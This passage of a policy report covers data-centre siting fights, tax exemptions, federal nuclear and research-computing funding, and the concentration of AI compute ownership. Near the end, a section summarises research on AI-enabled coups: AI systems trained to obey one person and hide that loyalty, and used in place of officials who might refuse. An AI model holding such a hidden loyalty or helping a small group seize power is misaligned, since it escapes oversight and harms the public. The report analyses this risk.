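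Smaller projects still have to satisfy local officials. DataBank, a data-centre company, wants to add 15 MW in Orangetown, north of New York City. Its lawyer says the order does not apply to the project, but the town's planning board unanimously required a deeper environmental review after months of public protest, the Rockland County Business Journal reported.

### Virginia's sales-tax exemption

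More than 30 states exempt data centres from some or all of the sales tax they would normally owe on servers, or the equivalent "use tax" on servers bought from another state. Virginia's exemption covers servers, software, and supporting equipment such as generators and cooling. To qualify, a company signs an agreement with the state's economic development agency, normally promising to invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. The exemption runs until 2035, and companies that invest tens of billions of dollars can keep it longer.

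The revenue that the public gives up is

tax forgone = price of exempt equipment × tax rate

In Northern Virginia the combined sales tax rate is 6%, so $1 billion of servers would bring in $60 million without the exemption. About $43 million of that would come from the statewide rate of 4.3%, and the rest from local and regional taxes. If the owner replaced the servers every five years at the same price, the public would forgo $180 million over a 15-year lease. A campus with as much equipment as Abilene's, around $16 billion, would avoid $960 million in tax on each new set.

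The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, the Virginia legislature's auditor, estimated in 2024 that data centres supported 74,000 jobs in the state and added $9.1 billion a year to its economy. Most of these benefits came from construction, since a typical finished building employs only about 50 people. The exemption cost $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, or about $12,500 per job supported. The auditors calculated that the state recovered about 48 cents in other taxes for each dollar it gave up. At that rate, the $60 million exemption on $1 billion of servers would have a net cost of about $31 million.

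The job estimate includes jobs at suppliers and at the shops where workers spend their wages. It also counts the whole industry as a benefit of the exemption, although some data centres would have come to Virginia without a tax break because of its fibre-optic networks and closeness to Washington. The cost per job has probably risen since 2023, because AI servers are expensive and do not need more staff. By 2026 the exemption was costing nearly $2 billion a year, according to Potomac Local News, so unless employment had also doubled, Virginia was paying considerably more for each job.

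Senate Democrats in Virginia, led by the finance chair, Louise Lucas, tried to end or phase out the state's tax exemption for data centres in 2026. They argued that it mainly helped large companies such as Amazon while raising costs for ratepayers. Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats wanted to keep it, perhaps with environmental conditions, citing jobs and investment. The dispute contributed to a budget impasse and a special session. New York may have a similar dispute, since Hochul also wants to repeal her state's exemption, according to the Post-Journal's *Hochul to sign less restrictive data center delay* (2026).

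The tax exemption that the Virginia senators opposed benefits counties more than the state. The state loses most of the sales tax, while counties can tax the same computers every year as business property. The auditors found that the industry supplied up to 31% of local revenue in the counties with the most established data-centre markets. A county can therefore profit from a campus that costs the state money, which makes Prince William's refusals more surprising.

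A state that ends its exemption alone risks losing projects, because a developer with several possible sites can buy its servers for a campus elsewhere. If most large states ended theirs together, developers would have little reason to move, but each state gains by being the last to act. Lawmakers in many states are considering a pause or repeal, according to Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies (WXXI News, *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers*, 2026).

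### How many projects opponents have stopped

No public agency counts blocked data centres. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, reported that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Heatmap, an energy news and data company, counted at least 25 projects cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, four times as many as in 2024.

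The trend is clear, but the dollar figures exaggerate what opponents have achieved. They include all the investment developers announced, much of which might never have happened, and they combine delays with cancellations. A county's refusal may also leave the industry no worse off if the developer was already pursuing other sites for the same campus. A project's status can also change, as with Project Blue, which looked blocked in August 2025 but is now under construction.

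Americans were already divided in September 2025, when a Heatmap poll found that 44% would support a data centre near their home and 42% would oppose one. A county board mostly hears from people who live near the site, so national averages matter less than they might seem to.

### Whether refusal only moves a project

Newspapers often describe local opponents as wanting the benefits of AI without the buildings. Newsday reported a similar argument from New York's construction unions, who warned that a moratorium would cost jobs and send data centres elsewhere. If a company builds the same campus in the next state, the country's electricity use and emissions may hardly change, and the county that refused loses the tax revenue. Its residents may still face higher bills, since a QTS campus in Pennsylvania could raise PJM's capacity price for households in Virginia too. The campus might also go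 to a poorer county with fewer lawyers, or to a federal site, where local zoning has less force.

But noise, traffic and the loss of farmland are local, so a county that refuses a campus avoids them. Moving the project can also be an improvement if the next site is an old industrial area with a strong grid connection and few neighbours. A credible threat to refuse also gives a community bargaining power. Beale found a way to use much less water only after Tucson rejected its first plan, which suggests the city could have demanded more from the start.

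The displacement argument is strongest when a county acts alone and the developer has another site ready. It weakens as more places refuse, because few good sites can get power early and a year's delay can cost an AI company billions of dollars. This gives companies good reason to offer better terms, but local officials can get them only if they negotiate before they sell the land.

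## What the federal government still funds: the Three Mile Island loan and research computers

Counties and states influence data centres mainly by granting or refusing permission and by taxing or exempting the equipment. The federal government also spends money, as it has for decades, by lending to power companies and providing computers for public research. In 2025 the Energy Department agreed to lend $1 billion for restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, although Microsoft had already promised to buy all the electricity. The department also began sharing the cost of laboratory computers with the companies that supply them.

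### A closed reactor with one buyer

Three Mile Island lies in the Susquehanna River near Harrisburg. Unit 2 partly melted down in 1979, in the country's worst accident at a commercial nuclear plant, and never ran again. Unit 1 ran until 2019, when its owner, Exelon, closed it because it was losing money and Pennsylvania's lawmakers had refused to subsidise it. Constellation Energy, which Exelon later spun off, announced in 2024 that it would spend $1.6 billion to restart the unit (McDermott, *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*, Associated Press, 2026). Constellation now calls the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center.

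The reactor can generate 835 MW, so the restart costs about $1,900 per kilowatt, little more than half what the gas plants planned for Portsmouth would cost. A reactor's fuel is also cheap.

Microsoft has agreed to buy power equal to the plant's entire output for 20 years, at more than today's prices. The plant will feed the PJM grid, and Microsoft's data centres will draw from the grid wherever they are. No private line will connect the plant to a Microsoft data centre, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TMI owner says Pa. nuclear plant is on track to reopen* (2026). If Microsoft needs less electricity than expected, it must still pay for the plant's output or resell it, so it bears most of the risk of weak demand. Constellation bears the risk that the restart fails or costs too much.

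Amazon's original deal at the Susquehanna nuclear plant would have taken power away from other customers, whereas Crane will add supply to PJM equal to about an eighth of the shortfall in the July auction. Other customers will gain less if Microsoft opens new data centres in the region, because those could use as much power as the plant adds.

### The licence and the grid connection

An owner that tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) it has permanently closed a reactor loses permission to run it. Constellation has therefore asked the NRC for an exemption from that rule and for three changes to the plant's licence. By August 2026 the NRC had approved a licence amendment concerning fuel, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026). World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported that the NRC and the Energy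 Department finished their environmental review in September and found no significant impact. That finding allows a decision on the restart but does not authorise the restart itself.

The licence would run only to 19 April 2034. Microsoft's 20-year contract should last until about 2047, so roughly 13 of those years depend on an extension that the NRC has not yet granted. Constellation plans to request an extension to 2054. The risk is moderate because the NRC has granted similar extensions to other plants.

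The grid connection looked like a bigger obstacle, because PJM warned that the plant might have to wait until 2031 for it. In June 2026 FERC let Constellation move 760 MW of capacity interconnection rights to Crane from its Eddystone plant near Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). These rights let a plant deliver a set amount of power that PJM can count as capacity. Eddystone, which burns oil and gas, had been due to close, but the Trump administration has kept it open under special permission. Constellation says the plant can run without the rights.

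Constellation plans to load fuel in spring 2027 and expects the plant to restart in the second half of that year, earlier than its original target of 2028. The site has more than 550 permanent employees, about 145 of whom worked there before the closure.

The restart date is still uncertain, because no commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it. The Palisades plant in Michigan is closest to doing so, but its owner, Holtec, paused fuel loading after a fuel assembly tilted. TMI Alert, a local group, calls Constellation's plans rushed and incomplete. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told McDermott that restarted plants need more spending on safety, partly because their designers planned for the weather of their time.

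### What a federal loan changes

The Energy Department usually describes its support as a $1 billion loan. Strictly, the lender is the Federal Financing Bank, an arm of the Treasury, and the department guarantees repayment. Constellation's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, gives the main terms:

- The interest rate is 0.375 percentage points above what the Treasury pays on debt of similar length.
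- Constellation can borrow up to 80% of eligible costs it has already incurred, to a maximum of $1 billion.
- It pays only interest until 17 November 2055, when the whole principal falls due.
- The loan is unsecured, but Constellation owes the money whether or not the reactor ever runs.

The first effect is cheaper borrowing. If Constellation borrows the full $1 billion at one percentage point less than it would otherwise pay, it saves $10 million a year. Crane would generate 6.8 TWh a year if it ran at about 93% of capacity, as Constellation's other reactors do. The saving would then be about $1.50 per megawatt-hour, or less than 2% of a hypothetical power price of $80.

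The actual difference may be less than one percentage point. In January 2026 Constellation sold 40-year bonds at 5.875%, according to *Debt and Credit Agreements*, a note in its annual report. If long-term Treasury debt paid 4.8% when Constellation drew the loan, the federal loan's rate would be 5.175%, and the company would save $7 million a year.

The second effect is on who bears the loss in a default. If Constellation stopped paying, the Energy Department would repay the Federal Financing Bank and then try to recover the money from the company. The department and the bank both belong to the government, so taxpayers would bear any loss. A failed restart alone would not cause one, because Constellation would have to repay the whole loan early if it abandoned the project, and it owns the country's largest nuclear fleet. Taxpayers lose only if the whole company cannot pay, so the loan is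 far safer for them than the federal guarantee for AI investment that OpenAI's finance chief suggested in 2025.

The government is still relying on Constellation's ability to repay over the long term. The principal is due about eight years after Microsoft's contract should end and a year after the latest date Constellation now hopes to keep the plant running. A bank lending against this project alone would probably want to be repaid before the contract expired.

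### Whether Constellation needed it

Constellation announced in June 2025 that the restart was ahead of schedule and aiming for 2027, and the federal loan closed that November. SAN's *Why the government is spending $1B to restart Three Mile Island* reports that Joe Dominguez, the company's chief executive, said the loan had let it "vastly expedite" the restart, but the timing does not support this. Constellation had borrowed nothing under the loan when it filed its annual report in early 2026, more than a year into the work, and it had $4.46 billion unused on its main bank credit line at the end of 2025. The first federal money could arrive as late as May 2027, around the time that fuel goes into the reactor.

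Greg Beard, a senior adviser in the Department of Energy's loan office, said that Constellation could have finished the project without federal funding, according to NucNet, but argued that cheaper capital would "make power cheaper for those PJM ratepayers". The department's *Energy Department Closes Loan to Restart Nuclear Power Plant in Pennsylvania* (2025) likewise promised lower electricity costs.

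The loan seems unlikely to lower electricity prices. A contract signed a year before the loan fixes Microsoft's price, and PJM's market price depends on the most expensive plant it needs, not on Constellation's interest costs. The restarted reactor could lower prices in PJM by adding supply, but the loan contributes to that only if the reactor would otherwise have stayed closed or opened later. Most of the $10 million a year therefore probably goes to Constellation's shareholders, unless the contract requires the company to share the money with Microsoft.

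Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told McDermott that he could not think of a worse use of taxpayers' money, because these are low-risk projects with plenty of demand. Jennifer Gordon of the Atlantic Council, also a think tank, called the loans a terrific way to use federal finance to get needed electricity. James Richards of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes nuclear power, told SAN that the loan is an investment because the government earns interest. The subsidy is the gap between the federal rate and the market rate, plus a small risk of default, rather than the full $1 billion.

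For Crane, Spencer has the better argument. Its owner had a strong balance sheet and a 20-year contract with one of the world's richest buyers, and the restart was already ahead of schedule. The case for federal money is better at Palisades, which had no technology company as its main customer. Its owner, Holtec, had begun dismantling the plant when Michigan's government encouraged it to restart the plant instead. The state contributed $300 million, and the Biden administration approved a $1.5 billion loan in 2024. Public money may well have decided whether Palisades reopened. The third restart, NextEra's Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, looks more like Crane, since Google has signed a long-term contract there. The department is lending up to $4.4 billion for all three.

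Other federal help matters more to Crane than the interest rate. If FERC's decision on the connection rights brings the plant into service a year earlier, the extra output would be worth about $540 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. Tax credits may also be worth far more than the lower rate. CleanTechnica's *Refurbished Three Mile Island Payment Structure Is Not Quite What It Seems* (2024) cited an estimate of nearly $200 million a year for Constellation and Microsoft, about 20 times the saving from a one-point lower rate. The estimate predates Congress's 2025 changes to energy tax credits, so the final figure could differ.

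### The National AI Research Resource

Constellation could have borrowed the money elsewhere, but a university researcher who needs a thousand AI chips for three months has fewer choices. Renting them at a hypothetical $3 an hour each would cost about $6.6 million, more than most research grants.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a federal programme meant to close some of this gap. In January 2023, a task force ordered by Congress proposed a full system costing $2.6 billion over six years. A year later, the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, started a much smaller pilot with other agencies and private partners.

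Researchers and teachers apply to the pilot with a short proposal. If reviewers accept it, the applicants receive time on a public supercomputer or credits for a commercial cloud company. The pilot also offers datasets, AI models, software and training. It has supported several hundred research projects, but it does not give universities money to build their own large computers.

Private donations make up a large part of what the pilot offers. At the launch, Nvidia pledged $30 million over two years, including $24 million in computing, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. The foundation asked Congress for $30 million for the pilot in the 2025 fiscal year, but that figure understates the public share because agencies also contribute time on supercomputers they had already paid for from other budgets. Donated credits can also cost the donor less than their face value, especially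 if the chips would otherwise have stood idle.

In 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a longer-term operations centre for up to $35 million over five years, or up to $7 million a year. This would pay for coordinating the programme rather than for many new chips. Supporters in Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR permanently in law, in 2023 and again in 2025. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration also favoured a lasting but "lean" NAIRR.

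### The Genesis Mission and the laboratories' new machines

The Energy Department has far more computing power than the National Science Foundation. On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order starting the Genesis Mission, which requires the department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform. Scientists are meant to use it to train models on research data, propose experiments and run some of them in automated laboratories. The order gave the department 270 days, until about 21 August 2026, to demonstrate a first version on at least one scientific problem.

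Like Trump's order on permits, this one provides no money of its own. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million of related investments, largely for models, shared data systems and laboratory automation. It also signed memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. These set out intentions to collaborate but do not commit a company to supply a specific amount of computing.

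The larger change is in how the department gets its machines. Traditionally it buys them outright through a competition, as it did with El Capitan for about $600 million. At Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and Oak Ridge, which run the main machines for open science, a committee of outside experts awards most of the computing time. The largest programme, INCITE, allocates up to 60% of the machines' time, and researchers who publish their results pay nothing.

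In October 2025 the department announced a different arrangement. Nvidia and Oracle would work with it on two machines at Argonne, Equinox with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Solstice with 100,000. AMD would supply two at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery, in a partnership worth about $1 billion in public and private money. An Energy Department official told Reuters that under the AMD deal the department would host the computers, the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. Discovery only partly fits this arrangement, because Oak Ridge had sought bids for it in 2024 through an ordinary procurement.

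A company that pays for a machine presumably owns it, at least at first. It also receives part of the computing time, which it can use or perhaps sell, and a site where the government has already arranged land, security and a power connection. The connection may be the most valuable of these because developers wait so long for electricity. The laboratory gets a machine much sooner than it could buy one. AMD and the department expected Lux to be running within about six months, while Discovery was due in 2028.

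The partners did not say in the October announcements how they would divide computing time, so the number of chips alone does not show how much computing public researchers would get. If the companies kept half of the time on Solstice, public researchers would have the equivalent of 50,000 GPUs. The partners also need to agree on who has priority when both sides want the machine, and whether a committee of scientists or the companies choose the projects. A laboratory that owns its computer can make these decisions itself.

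### How large the public machines are

A cabinet of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws about 130 kW, or 1.8 kW per GPU including its share of the other equipment. This table uses the 1.8 kW figure to estimate the IT load of the Argonne machines and the number of GPUs that would fit in Abilene.

| System | Main user | AI chips | IT load |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Nuclear weapons laboratories | About 44,000 | About 30 MW |
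| Equinox | Argonne and partners | 10,000 | About 18 MW |
| Solstice | Argonne and partners | 100,000 | About 180 MW |
| Stargate, Abilene | OpenAI | About 450,000 | 824 MW |

Solstice would be a very large scientific computer, but it would have less than a quarter of the capacity of one commercial campus, and the companies would use part of Solstice's capacity. Portsmouth would be larger than either, with about 1.5 million newer GPUs in the half that Nvidia is guaranteeing. The National Science Foundation designed Horizon, its next big computer for universities, with about 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, less than a hundredth of Abilene's total.

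Chip counts are a fair measure of a computer's usefulness for training AI models, but a poor one for some other scientific work. El Capitan's chips do very precise arithmetic, which is necessary for simulating nuclear weapons but mostly unnecessary for AI. A weather or fusion researcher might therefore prefer El Capitan to a larger machine built for AI.

### Building a public system or renting one

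Supporters of a larger public system argue that companies should not decide which research is possible. A firm can stop donating credits when chips become scarce, and it has little reason to help a researcher who wants to test its products for faults. Donated credits can also tie a laboratory to one company's software. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups often critical of large technology companies, warned in 2021 that a national resource built on commercial clouds would strengthen the firms whose dominance it was supposed to offset.

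Cost can favour ownership too. Ho, King and colleagues at Stanford University (2021), in *Building a National AI Research Resource*, estimated that renting from a commercial cloud would cost several times as much as a dedicated government machine in constant use. Prices have changed a great deal since then, but the reasoning still holds:

cost per hour used = (purchase cost ÷ hours in service + running cost per hour) ÷ share of hours used

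Abilene's buildings and equipment cost about $68,000 per GPU, or $1.55 an hour over five years. If power and staff add $0.45 an hour, a public machine costs $2.22 for each GPU-hour used when it is busy 90% of the time and $4 when it is busy half the time. If renting costs $3 per GPU-hour, the government should own the machine as long as researchers would keep it busy more than two thirds of the time. This slightly overstates the cost of owning, because the buildings last much longer than five years. Researchers usually request more supercomputer time than is available, so high use is a reasonable assumption.

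Renting chips from a cloud company can take weeks, while a public purchase usually takes years and may deliver a machine that is already a generation old. Researchers who need 5,000 GPUs for one month and 100 for the rest of the year would leave their own machine mostly idle. Renting also saves the government from having to find a site and a power connection. But the government would have to pay the market price, so a fixed research budget would buy less computing whenever prices rose. In 2026, Oracle's customers were paying 20% more when they renewed contracts for old GPUs.

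Neither approach would let universities match the leading AI companies. At Abilene's cost, the entire $2.6 billion that the task force proposed would have paid for about 69 MW of IT load, less than one of the eight buildings there. But most academic work does not need that much. Researchers can study how models fail, test ways to make them safer or train specialised scientific models with hundreds or a few thousand GPUs. A sensible public system would probably own enough computers for this steady demand and rent more for occasional large experiments.

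Money is the more immediate limit. The $30 million that the National Science Foundation requested for the pilot in 2025 would rent about 1,140 GPUs for a year at $3 an hour each. If the government owned the GPUs instead of renting them, it would make little difference to a university group trying to reproduce a result that a company obtained with 100,000.

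## Who controls AI computing capacity, and what that control allows

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Solstice, the largest public research computer planned at Argonne, would add about 1% to the world total. Other companies have control because they design the chips, hold the electricity contracts or decide what the computers do. A company that leads in one of these areas may have almost no control in another.

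### Chips, ownership, power and use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined peak speed of about 20 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. Google's own chips, called TPUs, accounted for nearly 4 million of these H100-equivalents, and Nvidia designed most of the rest. Nvidia's customers have some bargaining power, because four or five of them bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Manufacturing is far more concentrated than design, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all depend on one company, TSMC in Taiwan, to make their most advanced chips.

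Google owns the most AI computing capacity, about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any they rent abroad. Epoch AI counts chips as belonging to the company that seems to control them, even if outside investors own a share or lenders hold them as collateral. The 71% figure is therefore a better guide to who runs the chips than to who would lose money on them.

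Power contracts are harder to count because utilities and their customers keep many of them confidential, so electricity use serves as a rough proxy. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, estimate that the data centres of the five hyperscalers and Apple used about 118 TWh in 2024, or 28% of the world total cited in the paper. These companies hold a much larger share of AI chips. But contracts for future supply may matter more than present use, since a newcomer with money and chips can still wait years for a connection.

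Some of the largest users of AI computing capacity rent most of it from other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. These figures are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five used about 38% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost everything they used.

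Their share could grow quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating capacity. Epoch AI considers what would happen if they quadrupled their computing every year while the world total tripled:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

They would have 36% after two years and 84% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration rather than a forecast. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion, so growth at this rate would soon require an extraordinary amount of money.

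### The concentration index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of every firm's squared percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Ownership of AI chips falls short of the 1,800 points above which the 2023 federal merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated. The measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds the squares of each owner's percentage share, so ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. Google's 25% contributes 625 points. The other four hyperscalers share 46%, which adds 529 points if they split it evenly, for a total of 1,154. An uneven split, and some medium-sized owners among the remaining 29%, could raise the total to about 1,600, assuming that Google is still the largest owner, each of the other four has at least 5%, and nobody else has more than 5%.

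The result depends heavily on what one counts as the market:

| Market | Shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of AI chips, worldwide | Google 25%, four others averaging 11.5% | About 1,150 to 1,600 |
| Users of AI chips, worldwide | Five developers with 4 to 11% each | About 330, or more if other users are large |
| The five developers alone | 10 to 28% each | About 2,200 |
| Makers of advanced AI chips | TSMC, if it has 90% | At least 8,100 |

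A business choosing between leading AI models faces something like the third market. A startup looking for chips to rent faces a smaller version of the first, because Meta has no cloud business and Google keeps about half of its capacity for itself. The index also doesn't measure how much capacity is available at a given time. A developer that needs 50,000 GPUs next month can rent only those not already in use or reserved, however many companies own chips.

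A more serious weakness is that the index treats every firm as an independent rival, when many firms in AI computing are each other's shareholders, landlords, guarantors and customers.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, ordered five companies to hand over documents about their partnerships. A year later, its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google.

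The staff found that the developers had to spend much of this money on their investors' cloud services, which the staff called circular spending. The cloud companies also received shares in the developers or rights to their profits and, in some cases, advance notice of important decisions. The cloud companies could see technical and financial information that might help them build competing models. The developers got cheaper computing and access to the cloud companies' customers. The staff did not judge whether any of this was illegal. The law firm Troutman wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the report's significance was uncertain under the Trump administration.

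Since then the developers have become less tied to a single supplier, but they have committed to pay their suppliers far more. The FTC's report described Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI now also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. In 2023 Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had committed at least $475 billion to cloud companies, and that it must pay much of this whether or not it uses the computers. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI account for $389.9 billion of the total.

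Nvidia has also become a large investor. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI shrank to a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* that Nvidia spent that amount on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier. Critics say Nvidia is paying for its own sales, but customers must have bought most of their chips with other money, even if every dollar Nvidia invested came back as a chip order, because $58.1 billion is only about half of its revenue in the last three of those months.

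Anthropic also rents computing capacity from SpaceX, a direct competitor. In May 2026 it took all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2. The price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that by November there were two agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can give notice on one from January 2027 and on the other from March. The turbines in Southaven supply Colossus 2, so a court order to shut them down could interrupt Anthropic's computing as well as Grok's.

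Owning shares in a developer doesn't necessarily bring voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company formed by its seven founders has 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and that a separate trust chooses most of the board. Business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Amazon and Google therefore have more influence over Anthropic as suppliers than as shareholders. A supply contract can also shut out competing suppliers. At Portsmouth, where Nvidia is guaranteeing $105 billion, OpenAI must use Nvidia's AI equipment almost exclusively.

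### Refusing access or raising the price

A cloud company that builds its own models, or owns part of a developer, has a reason to favour itself or that developer when chips are scarce. It could turn away a rival's order, delay it, or charge more when a contract comes up for renewal. FTC staff described this incentive but did not report that any company had deliberately acted on it. They found that scarcity hurt smaller customers. In 2023 one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed GPUs for short periods. Another internal document included a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, and it mentioned hoarding.

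The agreement between Anthropic and SpaceX gives some idea of how much a supplier could gain from a customer that can't leave easily. PitchBook (2026) estimated that a sudden move out of SpaceX's sites would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Suppose that in January 2027, with 29 months left at the original price of $1.25 billion a month, SpaceX threatened to give notice unless Anthropic paid more. Anthropic would save money by accepting any increase that cost less than moving:

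largest acceptable increase = cost of moving ÷ months left

That is $103 million to $172 million a month, or 8 to 14% of the rent. The calculation assumes that Anthropic could find the same capacity elsewhere at the same price. If it could not, SpaceX could ask for much more.

SpaceX would also lose a very large customer, and Anthropic has other suppliers. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* argues that Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller laboratory because it has spread its computing among several providers. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, but the increase alone is poor evidence of abuse, because a shortage would have raised the price even with many more competitors. The danger seems greatest for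 small developers and universities, which have no second supplier ready and buy too little computing to be worth keeping as customers.

### One failure spreading through shared debt

Anthropic has made long-term commitments to its suppliers, but most of its customers pay according to use and can leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 customers had signed for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to its suppliers by October. If customers spent much less than expected, Anthropic would have to cover the difference or default, and the loss would pass to companies that had borrowed to build for it.

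Some of those debts depend on other suppliers' credit. Forkast describes a company created to buy Google's TPUs with borrowed money and lease them to Anthropic. The senior lenders rely on the credit of Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, rather than on Anthropic's. As with Nvidia's guarantee for Portsmouth, a chip supplier could lose money on the debt while also losing orders. Nvidia would also lose on its shares in AI companies, which is why the analyst James Kisner told Osmonbekov that it was "double exposed". Its credit guarantees total $118 billion, about as much as its revenue in a single quarter. Nvidia could probably survive paying all of that, but banks and bond investors might then be much less willing to lend to the next project.

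Parekh (2026) writes in *‘Hope Against Hope’ in AI* that the Federal Reserve has flagged nearly $1 trillion of bank exposure to AI. Exposure is the amount at stake, and losses would be smaller because many borrowers are very profitable and much of the lending has collateral.

Cape Fear Advisors also counts $213.8 billion of conditional commitments in Anthropic's contracts, which depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits, or which one side can end early. Cancelling a deal limits the damage if the supplier has not yet borrowed or built anything, but after that, Anthropic's exit only moves the loss to the supplier and its lenders. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could absorb such losses far more easily than a young company with one large tenant, so each supplier's share of total commitments matters less than how much it has borrowed.

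### Firms too important to let fail

A government may rescue a company if too many others depend on it. Lenders who expect a rescue charge the company less interest, which encourages it to borrow and build more. David Sacks rejected a federal bailout for AI companies in November 2025, but it is easiest to rule out a bailout while the companies can pay their debts. The Pentagon has since told a court that Grok was one of only four proprietary models able to serve national security purposes. If the government believes this, it would be hard for it to let one of the four shut down.

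A data-centre company is easier to close than a bank because it has no depositors who can withdraw their money in a day. A bankruptcy court can suspend its debts while the computers keep running, and lenders would rather have a working campus than an idle one. If one developer failed, another could take over its leases, as Sacks argued. The government could therefore let shareholders and lenders take the losses while it kept essential services going. That would be harder if several developers failed together, because nobody would be left to rent the buildings and regulators would have little time to arrange buyers for so many sites.

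### Political influence

A few firms can organise and lobby more easily than thousands of small ones, and officials listen to a company that promises tens of billions of dollars of investment. The political fund Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The Justice Department and Mississippi's governor asked a court to end the pollution case against xAI in Southaven. It is hard to prove that a company's size or contacts caused such support, since the Pentagon had its own reasons for wanting xAI's model, Grok.

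The companies often fail to get what they want. Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the Southaven case, OpenAI retracted its suggestion of a federal guarantee within hours, and New York suspended permits for the largest data centres. The companies also have conflicting interests, as Microsoft and We Energies did in Wisconsin. Their influence is probably strongest on questions where they agree and few voters pay attention, such as the tax treatment of servers.

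### A small group gaining power through AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes a more extreme risk. People trying to seize power have usually needed help from many soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. They would not need that help if AI systems could do the work. A company or government leader might train such systems to obey one person, hide that loyalty from everyone else, or keep the most capable systems from rivals.

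Control over computing matters because computing capacity limits how many AI systems a group can run. If one H100-equivalent could run one system that did an official's job, the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could run 1.7 million such systems. Nobody has yet seized power by using AI systems in place of officials, so the argument that someone could rests on reasoning about future systems and on the history of coups. The risk deserves attention even if its probability is low, because the harm could be very hard to reverse.

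The division between owners and users provides some protection. OpenAI's leaders can't run their models at full scale without Microsoft, Oracle and other owners, any of which could cut off access to its computers if it understood what was happening. The five leading developers also have fairly similar amounts of computing capacity, so a rival could detect or resist an attempt by one of them. Both protections would weaken if a developer owned most of the computers it used, as Google does, or if OpenAI and Anthropic came close to the 84% in Epoch AI's illustration.

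### The case for a few large owners

Large owners can provide computing more cheaply than small ones. They buy chips, transformers and turbines in bulk, and they can spread the cost of designing their own chips over millions of units, as Google does with its TPUs. They also keep machines busier because their customers' demand peaks at different times. Training a leading model needs tens of thousands of chips working closely together, so a hundred small data centres in different states could not easily replace one big campus.

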